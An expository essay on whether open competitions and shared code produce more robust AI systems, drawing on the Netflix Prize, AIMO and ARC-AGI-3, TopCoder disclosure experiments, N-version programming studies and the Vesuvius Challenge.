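# Open competitions and shared code as methods for developing robust AI systems

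## What an open competition is, and what it is supposed to achieve

An open competition is a way of developing technology in which an organiser sets a problem, lets outsiders attempt it, and ranks their solutions by rules published in advance. The Netflix Prize is one of the best-known examples in machine learning. Netflix (2006), which then rented films by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Entrants received more than 100 million past ratings and had to predict some 2.8 million others that Netflix had withheld. A team called BellKor won in 2009, having submitted its entry twenty minutes before the only other team to reach the 10 per cent target, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*.

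Advocates of open competitions often combine them with publishing code and results. They argue that the two together produce more robust AI systems than one organisation builds in private. This argument rests on several separate claims, and it conflates two senses of the word "open".

### Open to enter, open to read

A competition is open to enter if outsiders can take part, with all entrants working on the same problem under published rules and a common scoring method. It can be open in this sense without making its results public. Open competitions are usually contrasted with closed development, in which one organisation works internally and does not publish its code, models or intermediate results.

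The Netflix Prize was open to entrants, but little of their work was made public. While it ran, Netflix kept every team's predictions private. A winner had to give the judges its source code and license the method to the company. Netflix then published a description on its website that was detailed enough for a competent programmer to reproduce the result, but it did not publish the code. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, a team could keep its method secret by not claiming the prize, in which case the public would have learned only its score. Other organisers require much more disclosure. The AIMO Prize, a series of contests in which AI systems solve olympiad-style mathematics problems, pays only teams that openly publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters.

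Developers also publish models without any contest. OpenAI released the language model gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, and entrants to the third AIMO contest then built their systems on it, including the one described in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026).

OpenAI released the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A model has open weights when its developer offers these numbers for download, often without the training data or the training code. Open source is an older and more demanding idea. For ordinary software, it means code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, applies the same four freedoms to AI in its Open Source AI Definition. But nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code,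 so it is less clear what a person needs in order to study or change a model properly.

In a non-binding text of May 2026, the G7 digital ministers (2026) describe openness as a spectrum with four grades. The most open models come with their weights, training code, the code to run them and the full training data, all under an open-source licence. In the next grade, the developer may withhold data that it cannot legally or technically share, as long as it describes the data in detail. "Open weights AI" comes only with the weights and the code to run them, still under an open-source licence, while "weights available AI" carries restrictions, such as limits on commercial use or on use in certain countries. The ministers' definition of "open weights" is narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any downloadable model.

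The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects to a definition of open source that lets a developer withhold some of the training data. He argues that these data are the real source code of a neural network because they program it, so a model with secret data is no more open source than a program with secret code. Calling a model "open" also doesn't establish what users may do with it, which depends on its licence. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that some models in the Chinese Qwen family carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, whereas Kimi K2, also Chinese, has a modified licence with extra conditions for very large commercial users.

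### Three kinds of robustness

NIST, the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining a system as robust if it keeps working equally well when conditions vary. Conditions can worsen in different ways, and a system that copes with one may fail at another.

Some inputs cause errors without anyone intending harm, simply because the system's training did not cover them. A dictation program trained on adults in quiet rooms may mistranscribe a child speaking in a moving car. Early tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, produced an extreme case. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had hand-built supporting software, and 0 per cent on a game that was new to it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Later models do far better on the benchmark as a whole, but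 the example still shows that a high score on known material does not guarantee a good result on new material.

Deliberate attack is a harder test. A spam filter may catch nearly all ordinary junk mail and still let through every message from a sender who has worked out which words trigger it and spells them differently. Average performance is a poor guide to how well the filter will withstand an attack, because the attacker looks for the inputs the filter handles worst.

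A system may also run for a long time with nobody watching. Suppose a program reorders stock for a shop while the owner is away for a month. In the first week it misreads a delivery note and bases its next order on the wrong count, and by the fourth week the storeroom is full of lamp oil. No single step looks absurd, but the errors feed into later decisions and cause damage. A person glancing at the shelves would have stopped this early on.

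The same stock program might run for a year without drifting and then pay the first forged invoice it receives. So the claim that a contest has produced a "robust" system is incomplete without a description of what the system is robust against.

### The argument in four premises

The case for open competition as a route to robust AI can be set out as follows.

1. Many separate attempts find better solutions than one.
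2. Sharing lets attempts build on each other without destroying effort or variety.
3. The contest's score measures the robustness that is wanted.
4. Publishing the result helps those who repair it more than those who attack it.

Part of the case for premise 1 is arithmetic. If each of twenty teams has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If all twenty follow the same approach, so that they succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 10 per cent. The chance of success therefore depends on the number of *different* attempts. These need not come from outsiders, since a rich company can set several teams on one problem. Netflix itself tried an alternative to Cinematch in-house before it turned to the public. But a contest can bring in more people, including people with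 ideas that the company would not have thought to pay for.

A team that can see a rival's solution need not repeat the rival's work, but it may also drop its own unusual idea to refine the leading solution, or stop trying because others will copy whatever it finds. These effects depend largely on when solutions are shared. Entrants see each other's solutions during the contest under intermediate disclosure, and only afterwards under final disclosure. In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) found in a field experiment that intermediate disclosure efficiently steered people towards improving existing approaches, but also limited experimentation and narrowed the search.

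Real contests mix the two. Besides the main prize, Netflix offered $50,000 each year for an improvement of at least 1 per cent on the previous best, and a team that took the money had to explain its method publicly, including to its rivals. IEEE Spectrum noted that by the end, the two leading entries both came from coalitions of former competitors who had joined forces to stay in the race. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, pays directly for sharing. Midway through its 2026 contest, it awarded $37,500 to the best open-source solutions.

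Premise 3 is easy to overlook because every contest has a score and the score looks objective. Netflix used the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch scored 0.9525, and the winner had to reach 0.8572. Netflix also split the withheld ratings into two parts without telling entrants which was which. It published scores on one part and used the other, a held-out test, to decide who qualified for the prize, so a team could not win merely by tuning its system to the public ranking. The withheld ratings were more recent than most of the training data, which made them slightly unfamiliar, but they came from the same customers and concerned the same films. This careful design protected a measure of accuracy, but the score did not measure resistance to attack or performance over months of unattended running. It did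 not even capture everything that mattered to Netflix. *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, published by Techdirt, explains that the company never put the winning solution into service, although it did use code from an earlier stage of the contest.

A program that can find a flaw to repair it can also find one for an attacker to exploit. Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers is therefore an important question for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automatic vulnerability repair, though it hardly matters for a film recommender. The wider dispute over open weights is about the same question. The G7 ministers, who generally favour openness, list dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks as things to weigh against its benefits.

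A person can reject one premise and keep part of the argument. For example, an organiser who thinks that publishing the code would mostly help attackers can still run a contest and keep the winning code private, much as Netflix did. Doubts about the score are more damaging, because if it measures the wrong thing, extra teams and freer sharing only help entrants reach the wrong goal sooner.

### What closed development offers

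A single organisation can tell one group to stop duplicating another's work, assign people to the dull parts of a system that no prize rewards, and make sure the parts fit together. Nobody has that authority in a contest, so twenty teams may each write the same data-cleaning code.

It can also keep secrets from attackers and competitors, and it can work on data that it could never share with outsiders. Netflix had to strip personal details from its customers' records before running its contest, and it altered some of the ratings to stop entrants from drawing certain inferences about its customers.

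Another difference is that a contest pays only its winners, whereas a company pays its engineers whether or not their ideas work, and can keep paying them for years. The team that won Netflix's first $50,000 Progress Prize reported more than 2,000 hours of work, according to Techdirt. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, estimated that, across all the hours entrants had worked, the company was getting "Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". That is a good deal for the organiser, but it is less clear that a contest can keep people maintaining a system after the prize has been awarded.

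Finally, a company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. If the model starts giving dangerous advice, the company can fix it for every user at once, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open models also come "as is", in the words of The Legal 500, with no warranty and no commitment to support, so a business that builds on one depends on others to repair the model's flaws. However, users of a closed system lose access to it whenever its owner decides to switch it off.

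### Why a fair comparison is hard

The obvious way to compare an open contest with a closed team would be to give both the same problem, time and money, then test their results in the same way. This seldom happens. In the Netflix Prize, the entrants and Cinematch, the company's own program, faced the same data, but the rules fixed Cinematch's score at the start, so later improvements to it could not change the target. The contest therefore compared almost three years of outside work with Cinematch as it was on the first day. It did not show what Netflix's own engineers would have achieved in those years with an extra million dollars.

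Mathematics contests bring the two methods closer together, but their scores are hard to compare. Nitarach cites an evaluation in which commercial models, given enough computing power, solved all 50 problems of the second AIMO contest, while the best entry in the contest had solved 34. Contest entrants, however, work under strict limits. In the third contest they had one graphics processor and five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes a problem. The difference in scores may reflect the hardware as much as how the work was organised.

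The contest results, too, are only partly a product of open competition. The best scores rose from 29 out of 50 in the first AIMO contest to 34 in the second and 46 on the leaderboard of the third. But when Nitarach tried more than twenty variations on his own entry to the third contest, mostly different instructions to the model and different settings, none reliably improved it. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b cut the average score from 39.3 to 31.0. Most of what his system could do therefore came from a model that a company had trained privately and then given away. Chance also affects the scores, since the same unmodified system scored between 34 and 42 across 21 runs.

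Small choices in testing can affect a score more than the difference one wants to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each move, and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, conceded "a potential parity issue" where companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this later OpenAI model reached 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,000, which is more than two thirds of the entire midway prize in the open contest on the same benchmark.

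Broad surveys of open and closed models do not solve this problem. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports that a discussion paper by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts the performance of open models at about 90 per cent of that of closed ones. But this comparison is of finished products, and a model with open weights may come from a laboratory that worked in complete secrecy until release, so its performance is not evidence for contests or for sharing during development. The public record is also skewed, because everyone can see when a contest fails to produce a winner, while a company can keep a failed project secret.

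Experiments can remove some of these confusions by holding the problem fixed and changing one rule at a time. Boudreau and Lakhani varied the timing of disclosure. Their result helps show how to run a contest, but only indirectly whether a contest does better than a well-funded team working in private.

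## Many separate attempts, and sharing during or after the contest

Parallel search means that several teams pursue different approaches to one problem at the same time, without coordinating. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked when the US Air Force should pay for several designs of the same system at once. He thought the case clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design would prove best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. The case is also stronger when the first months of work settle much of the uncertainty, because the buyer can then drop most of the designs before the expensive stages begin. Nelson adds that it may even be worthwhile to develop several systems completely and test them before awarding the production contract.

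An open competition shifts most of the cost of failed attempts from the organiser to the entrants. The Air Force would have had to fund every prototype, whereas most contest entrants earn nothing unless they win. Extra attempts therefore seem almost free to the organiser. Their value depends on how much they improve the best result, whether having many rivals discourages entrants, and whether the attempts are truly different.

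### How much extra attempts add

When an entry either works or fails, the gain from another attempt depends on how hard the problem is. A third attempt adds about eight percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds if each has a one-in-ten chance of success, but less than one point if each has a nine-in-ten chance.

Most contests score entries on a scale, so the organiser cares about the expected quality of the best one. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the attempts are independent. The expected quality of the best of *n* attempts is then

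μ + *m*ₙσ,

where *m*ₙ depends only on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, about 1.35 for seven and about 2.2 for 42. If the average entry scores 50 points and the standard deviation is 10, the best of seven should score between 63 and 64, and the best of 42 about 72. The first seven entries add more than the next 35. Even a thousand entries would bring the expected best only to about 82.

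By the same formula, a company that wanted to match the best of 42 entrants, on average, would need a single team whose expected score is 2.2 standard deviations above the average entrant's. Such a team is hard to find when entrants differ widely. On a routine problem, where σ is small, hiring somebody slightly better than average may be enough.

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. Entrants read the same textbooks, start from the same published code and make the same assumptions about the problem. The simplest way to include this is to split each entry's departure from the mean into a part that all entries share and a part of its own:

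quality of entry *i* = μ + σ(√*r* · *C* + √(1 − *r*) · *E*ᵢ).

Here *C* is the shared part, *E*ᵢ is the entry's own part, and *r* is the correlation between any two entries. *C* is the same for every entry, so picking the best one gains only from differences in *E*ᵢ, and the expected gain is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be if the entries were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain from 42 attempts falls from about 2.2 standard deviations to about 1.5, the same as from ten independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls to that of only four or five independent attempts.

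Nobody publishes *r* for a contest, but it is unlikely to be near zero when entrants build on the same model, as entrants in the third AIMO contest did with gpt-oss-120b. The number of registered teams, even if it is several thousand, is therefore a poor measure of how much searching has taken place.

The calculation also assumes that the organiser can recognise the best entry, and that people work just as hard when they have more rivals.

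### More rivals, less effort

Economists have often advised organisers to keep contests small, because entrants with many rivals have less chance of winning and may decide that the prize isn't worth the effort. Some models put the ideal number of competitors at two. But these models concern how hard each person works, and an organiser with an unsolved problem may care only about the best answer. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combines both effects in one model. Extra entrants weaken everybody's incentives but also provide more chances of an exceptional result, so whether open entry benefits the organiser depends on the problem.

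Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, looked for these effects in the records of TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Several hundred people typically entered each regular event. TopCoder divided them into virtual "rooms" of at most 20, gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and ranked people mainly against the others in their room. Room sizes varied because the entrants did not divide evenly and some never turned up. The researchers could therefore compare people who faced the same problem on the same day with different numbers of direct rivals. They had 9,661 observations, covering 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007, and adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room.

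Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points. The mean was about 283, so a room of 20 would be expected to score roughly 9 per cent less than a room of 15. The highest score in the room fell less than the other scores, which is expected if more people also bring more chances of a very good solution.

The effect of adding rivals depended on how uncertain the problem was, which Boudreau and colleagues measured by the number of fields it drew on, such as geometry, sorting or graph theory. One problem was to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. It needed only a standard piece of mathematics, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. Another, about passing and shooting in three-a-side basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a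 solution and 47 passed the tests. Adding rivals raised the best score on problems that combined several fields, where it also discouraged effort less, but on single-field problems the loss of effort outweighed the gain from extra attempts.

This supports the first premise of the case for open competition, but only for problems where the right approach is unclear. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers could not observe how hard people thought during the 75 minutes and inferred effort from scores instead. And 99 per cent of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the data cannot show whether 15 rivals do better than two, or what happens in a contest like the Netflix Prize, which drew submissions from more than 5,000 individuals and teams.

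Direct comparisons with in-house work are rarer. Lakhani described one in a talk recorded in Joho the Blog's *[berkman] Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation*, live notes whose writer warns that they may contain mistakes. NASA offered $30,000 for software to control the space station's solar panels so that their supports would not bend in shadow. About 2,000 people signed up and 459 submitted solutions. After two weeks, many of the solutions matched or slightly beat what NASA had developed with its contractors. That is impressive for the money, but the prize was not the whole cost. Somebody first had to turn an engineering problem into a task that strangers could attempt and a computer could score, which years of in-house work may have made possible.

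### Do separate programs fail separately?

A score on a scale can hide a more serious kind of correlation: two programs that differ in speed, length and design can still give wrong answers to the same rare inputs. This matters greatly for robustness because if every entry in a contest fails on the same inputs, the organiser cannot fix the problem by choosing a different winner or combining several entries.

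Engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, a method for safety-critical software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If failures are independent and each of three programs fails once in a thousand cases, two would fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities were each asked to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They could not discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program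 so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To find how many joint failures to expect, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that program *i* fails on a given case. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails is

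*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ · Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same case is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would produce about 127 such cases in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two in which eight of the 27 programs failed together. The difference between the expected and actual counts was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen level of confidence.

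Programs from different universities also failed together, so the shared failures did not come from classmates thinking alike. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points and see whether it is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The student with the most experience of real-time software made several mistakes that others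 had also made. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one program and leaves the common ones.

Separate attempts still helped. The published counts imply that, in a trio picked at random from the 27 programs, at least two fail in about 37 cases in a million. The average single program fails in about 700, so a majority vote would have made the system roughly 19 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed in only about one case in a million, and the improvement would have been several hundred times.

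Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Their original claims were modest, because they had studied one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by people with little professional experience, and did not know whether the result would extend to other software. But the burden of proof lies with anyone who assumes that separately written programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

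Language models can write dozens of versions of a program for the price of one programmer's afternoon. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the same anti-missile specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Twenty-one programs failed the acceptance test, and the agents had no chance to repair them. The numbers of joint failures on a million inputs were as follows.

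| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs, mainly because they failed less often overall. But they failed together 7 to 71 times as often as independence predicts, against about 10 times for the students. Three different languages produced almost the same count, which suggests that the agents misread or mishandled the same few situations in each, though the counts alone cannot prove it. The choice of problem may have added to the shared failures, because the 1986 specification has been public for decades and models from different vendors may have learned from the same discussions of it. According to Shape of Code, a shared specification could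 itself cause shared mistakes, but no known published study has tested this.

Counting teams, languages or even AI vendors is a poor way to measure variety among contest entries. Organisers would learn more by running all the good entries on the same difficult inputs and checking whether they fail on different ones.

### An experiment on when to share

Letting entrants read each other's code gives them more mistakes and ideas in common. It also creates what Boudreau and Lakhani call a trade-off between incentives and reuse, because easy copying weakens the reward for having an idea first. Credit is easier to assign for a finished product, such as a patented machine or published article, than for a useful fragment of code that six people have modified, because everyone can see what the product is and who made it.

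The timing of disclosure may also affect which approaches people try. Aircraft designers once tried several different kinds of landing gear. Fixed wheels worked well with streamlined covers, while retractable wheels required changes to the body of the aircraft. A designer could improve one kind step by step without discovering that another was better. If all the designers had seen an early success with covered wheels, they might have spent their time on better covers, or they might have avoided the crowded approach and tried something new. The effect of sharing on variety is therefore an empirical question.

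To study both effects, the researchers ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, and 733 people from 69 countries signed up. The task was a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School. Entrants had to write a program that worked out which gene segments had combined to form each of many genetic sequences. The platform tested every submission on 100,000 sequences and scored it on accuracy and speed.

Boudreau and Lakhani sorted people by skill and randomly divided them into three groups of almost equal size. Under final disclosure, entrants could not communicate or see each other's code until the contest ended. Under intermediate disclosure, each submission immediately appeared in a list with its author and score, and anyone in the group could open the full code. The mixed group worked under the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second, when all the first week's code also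 became visible. All three groups could see the public ranking throughout.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. Under final disclosure, the top five received $500, $250, $125, $75 and $50. Under intermediate disclosure, the top five shared half the money, starting with $250 for first place. The other half went to people whose earlier solutions the top five said they had used. Entrants had to name any earlier solutions they had used and estimate how much they had drawn on each, and their answers did not affect their own winnings.

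| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| Active entrants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Submissions per active entrant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| 75th percentile | 24 | 39 | 38 |
| Median | 13 | 24 | 11 |

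Fewer people took part when they had to share their work during the contest, and those who did made fewer submissions. The paper's table lists 3.90 submissions per entrant under intermediate disclosure, but 99 submissions from 33 people is 3.0 each. This is 57 per cent below the 6.93 under final disclosure, close to the 56 per cent fall reported in the paper's text. Entrants under intermediate disclosure also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10.0 compared with 14.1 under final disclosure, although only 60 per cent answered the survey.

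The best results nevertheless came from the group that shared during the contest. Its top score was 100, compared with 71 under final disclosure, and it reached that score with less than a third as many submissions. Sharing did little for the typical entrant, whose score was about the same under either rule. That might matter for a training programme meant to raise everyone's skill, but not for an organiser who wants one good program.

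Cutting the number of independent attempts from 46 to 33 lowers the expected best result by only about 0.13 standard deviations, which helps explain why the loss of entrants did so little damage. This figure would understate the loss if the strongest people had left, but Boudreau and Lakhani found no sign that the active entrants in the two groups differed in skill. A modest gain from copying would be enough to make up for losing 13 entrants of ordinary ability.

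### What copying did to the search

Under intermediate disclosure, 30 of the 33 active entrants opened other people's solutions, an average of 34 each. They looked mostly at early and high-scoring ones, and four fifths of this reading happened in the first week. More than 40 people who never submitted anything also read the code. Some may have been curious, while others may have seen how good the leading solutions were and decided not to compete.

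Three experts with doctorates checked all 654 submissions for ten basic techniques and counted each distinct combination as a separate approach. The sharing group tried 19 approaches, 30 per cent fewer than the closed group's 27. The sharing group's scores also rose together, staying close to the best so far, whereas the closed group's scores rose and fell with no obvious pattern.

The raw number of approaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sharing group also made far fewer submissions. It tried more approaches per submission, one for every five compared with one for every twelve. People who submit less will usually try fewer things, whether or not they copy. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that they cannot entirely separate the effects of copying and reduced effort.

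Their measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each approach's share of submissions, is more informative. It equals 1 if everyone uses the same approach and falls as people spread out. It was 0.149 under intermediate disclosure, the same as if submissions were divided equally among about seven approaches, and 0.099 under final disclosure, equivalent to about ten. Every submission under intermediate disclosure also used an approach whose best score in the whole experiment was above the median. People in that group had stopped spending time on methods that others had shown to be poor.

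That was an advantage in this contest, because the entrants converged on a very good solution while the closed group spent much of its additional effort on inferior ones. But the researchers warn that an early leader might also attract everybody to an approach that improves quickly and then reaches a limit, when a slower start elsewhere would have led further. They would use intermediate disclosure only for problems where people already know a good general approach and have much to gain from reusing each other's work, and final disclosure where wide experimentation is more valuable.

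Convergence can also reduce robustness. The contest scored speed and accuracy, and did not test whether the programs could handle corrupted data or deliberately misleading input. If entrants copy a fast method that fails on some unusual sequence, their programs will fail on it too, without losing points. The programs of 1986 shared faults even though their programmers had never seen each other's code. Open copying is unlikely to make shared faults less common unless readers of the code also find and repair them. We cannot tell from the experiment how often they did.

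### How far to trust the result

The clearest weakness is that only one group worked under each rule, despite the 733 participants, and people in the sharing group influenced each other. If one unusually gifted programmer was in that group and everyone else copied her, the group's best scores would rise even if the rule itself had little effect. According to the notes in Joho the Blog, Lakhani said that the winning solution came from the sharing group and that the next five were derived from it, so several high scores may reflect one person's breakthrough. Boudreau and Lakhani accepted this lack of replication in order to have large groups. They state that better quality at lower cost under intermediate disclosure "is not a generalizable finding", but think the trade-offs should carry over.

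The mixed group fell between the other two in active entrants, submissions, approaches and best score, which is some evidence that disclosure drove the differences. However, a third group does not replicate the comparison between the other two, and the pattern did not hold for ordinary entrants, since the mixed group had the highest median score.

The effect on effort is also hard to interpret. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent research, points out that the two main groups differed in payments as well as disclosure rules. First place was worth half as much under intermediate disclosure, and only that group could earn money from being credited by others. People may therefore have worked less because winning paid less, rather than because rivals could read their code. The reviewer adds that sharing gives weaker programmers a reason to take part, because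 they can copy a strong solution near the end. Even so, the reviewer found surprisingly little borrowing, and suggests that only skilled people could use what they read, or that people felt copying was wrong.

Fewer submissions don't necessarily mean less work, either. Someone who can read 30 scored programs has less need to test her own ideas on the platform. She may also have a good reason to wait to submit, and a rule that requires people to publish whatever they submit can't make them submit early. Lakhani said in his talk that one entrant under intermediate disclosure held his solution back until it was too late for anyone else to use it. He won the top prize in the second week and was shamed for it in the contest's forum.

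The ranking was visible in every group, so the experiment compared secret code with public code and did not test what happens when rivals cannot see each other's progress at all. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir examine that question with a mathematical model in *Designing Dynamic Contests*. Two competitors must complete two stages to win, and neither knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. News that a rival has completed it encourages the competitor who is behind, because it proves that the stage can be done, but also discourages them, because it shows that the rival has a lead.

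Silence affects people as well. Suppose a competitor thinks there is an even chance that the first stage is possible, and that, if it is, steady work should take a month on average, with success equally likely at any moment. After *t* months without success, her belief that it is possible falls, by Bayes' rule, to

*e*⁻ᵗ / (*e*⁻ᵗ + 1).

After three months, this is about 5 per cent, and she would probably give up. But a rival might have finished the stage long ago, and if the organiser had announced it, she could have learned that it was worth continuing. If everybody already knows that the stage is possible, she might learn from the announcement only that she is losing. Bimpikis and colleagues show that an organiser can sometimes get more effort by waiting before announcing progress than by announcing it at once or never.

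The mixed rule on TopCoder also delayed the release of code. Its entrants spent a week on their own ideas, trying almost as many approaches as the closed group, then had a week to learn from everyone's work. Lakhani said their performance rose sharply once they could see each other's work. Their best score was 83, compared with 71 for the closed group and 100 for the group that had shared from the start. A delayed release is the obvious rule to try next for an organiser who wants both variety and reuse. Preferably, many small groups would compete under each rule, so that one brilliant entrant cannot decide the result.

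## Rules that make rivals share their work

In the TopCoder experiment, the platform published each program in the sharing group as soon as its author submitted it. Most organisers have less control, because entrants can withhold working code for months. These organisers have to offer something in exchange, such as money, a place in the contest or an official score. The rules must also specify what entrants hand over, when, under what licence, and who checks that it works.

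### Paying for an explanation

Netflix used its annual Progress Prize to pay for a written account of the best method so far. Under the rules, a qualifying team had one week to deliver its source code and a description in English. The description had to cover the learning method, the tuning and the reasons for any improvement on the previous year's winner. Netflix engineers and independent judges then checked whether the code and description could reasonably have produced the team's predictions, but did not judge whether the program would be easy to maintain.

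The winner's licence to Netflix was non-exclusive, so the team could sell the same method to other companies. Rivals could read the description of the method but had to write their own programs from it. Netflix also reserved the right to use any ideas its staff remembered from reading an entry, even a losing one.

Researchers at AT&T Labs won the first Progress Prize in 2007 for improving on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent, according to Slashdot. That was more than four fifths of the 10 per cent target, achieved in about a year. The rest took until June 2009, even though every team could now read how the leaders had done it. Improvements usually get harder as a method approaches its limit, so the slower progress doesn't show that publication was useless.

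Entrants responded to the rules by merging, which was easy because one person could belong to several teams and each team decided how to divide its winnings. BellKor in BigChaos, which won the 2008 Progress Prize, was a union of two teams, and a third had joined them by the time they won the Grand Prize as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The rules also gave everyone 30 days to respond once an entry passed the 10 per cent mark on the public part of the test, which gave the remaining rivals time to form their own coalition. The two coalitions tied on the hidden part of the test. The rules ranked tied entries by time of submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million prize because it had submitted its entry twenty minutes earlier.

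Merging is a limited form of sharing because the members of a coalition share their work only with each other. It works particularly well in prediction contests, where averaging several models with different errors usually gives a better score than any one of them. But it also produces large, complicated systems.

The most useful thing shared in the Netflix contest may have been Netflix's own data, a set of 100 million ratings. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Engineering & Science, 2010) argues that the data mattered more than the prize money, because machine learning researchers had usually worked with far smaller collections. Entrants could use the ratings for research but not commercially.

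### Small prizes on the way to a large one

The Vesuvius Challenge began in March 2023 as a contest to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79. The scrolls are too fragile to unroll, so entrants work from three-dimensional X-ray scans. They first trace the crumpled layers of papyrus and flatten them on a computer, a step the organisers call segmentation, and then train a model to find the ink. To win the first Grand Prize of $700,000, entrants had until the end of 2023 to produce four passages of 140 characters each, with at least 85 per cent of the characters recoverable.

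The organisers worried that a grand prize alone would lead to "hoarding" (Vesuvius Challenge, 2024), because nobody would publish a partial solution that a rival could use to finish first. They added progress prizes about every two months, often of $1,000 to $10,000, and paid them only to people who published their code or research as open source. *Metascience of the Vesuvius Challenge* argues that a single large prize, even one worth as much to each entrant on average, would have produced less progress because people would have shared less and repeated more of each other's work.

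Small prizes should bring out the work of specialists more easily than that of the front-runners, especially near the deadline. Suppose a team has built a tool that raises its chance of winning $700,000 by two percentage points, but only while nobody else has it. Keeping the tool secret is worth $14,000 to the team, so a $5,000 progress prize will not persuade it to publish. But a student with no hope of solving the whole problem would gladly publish for $5,000.

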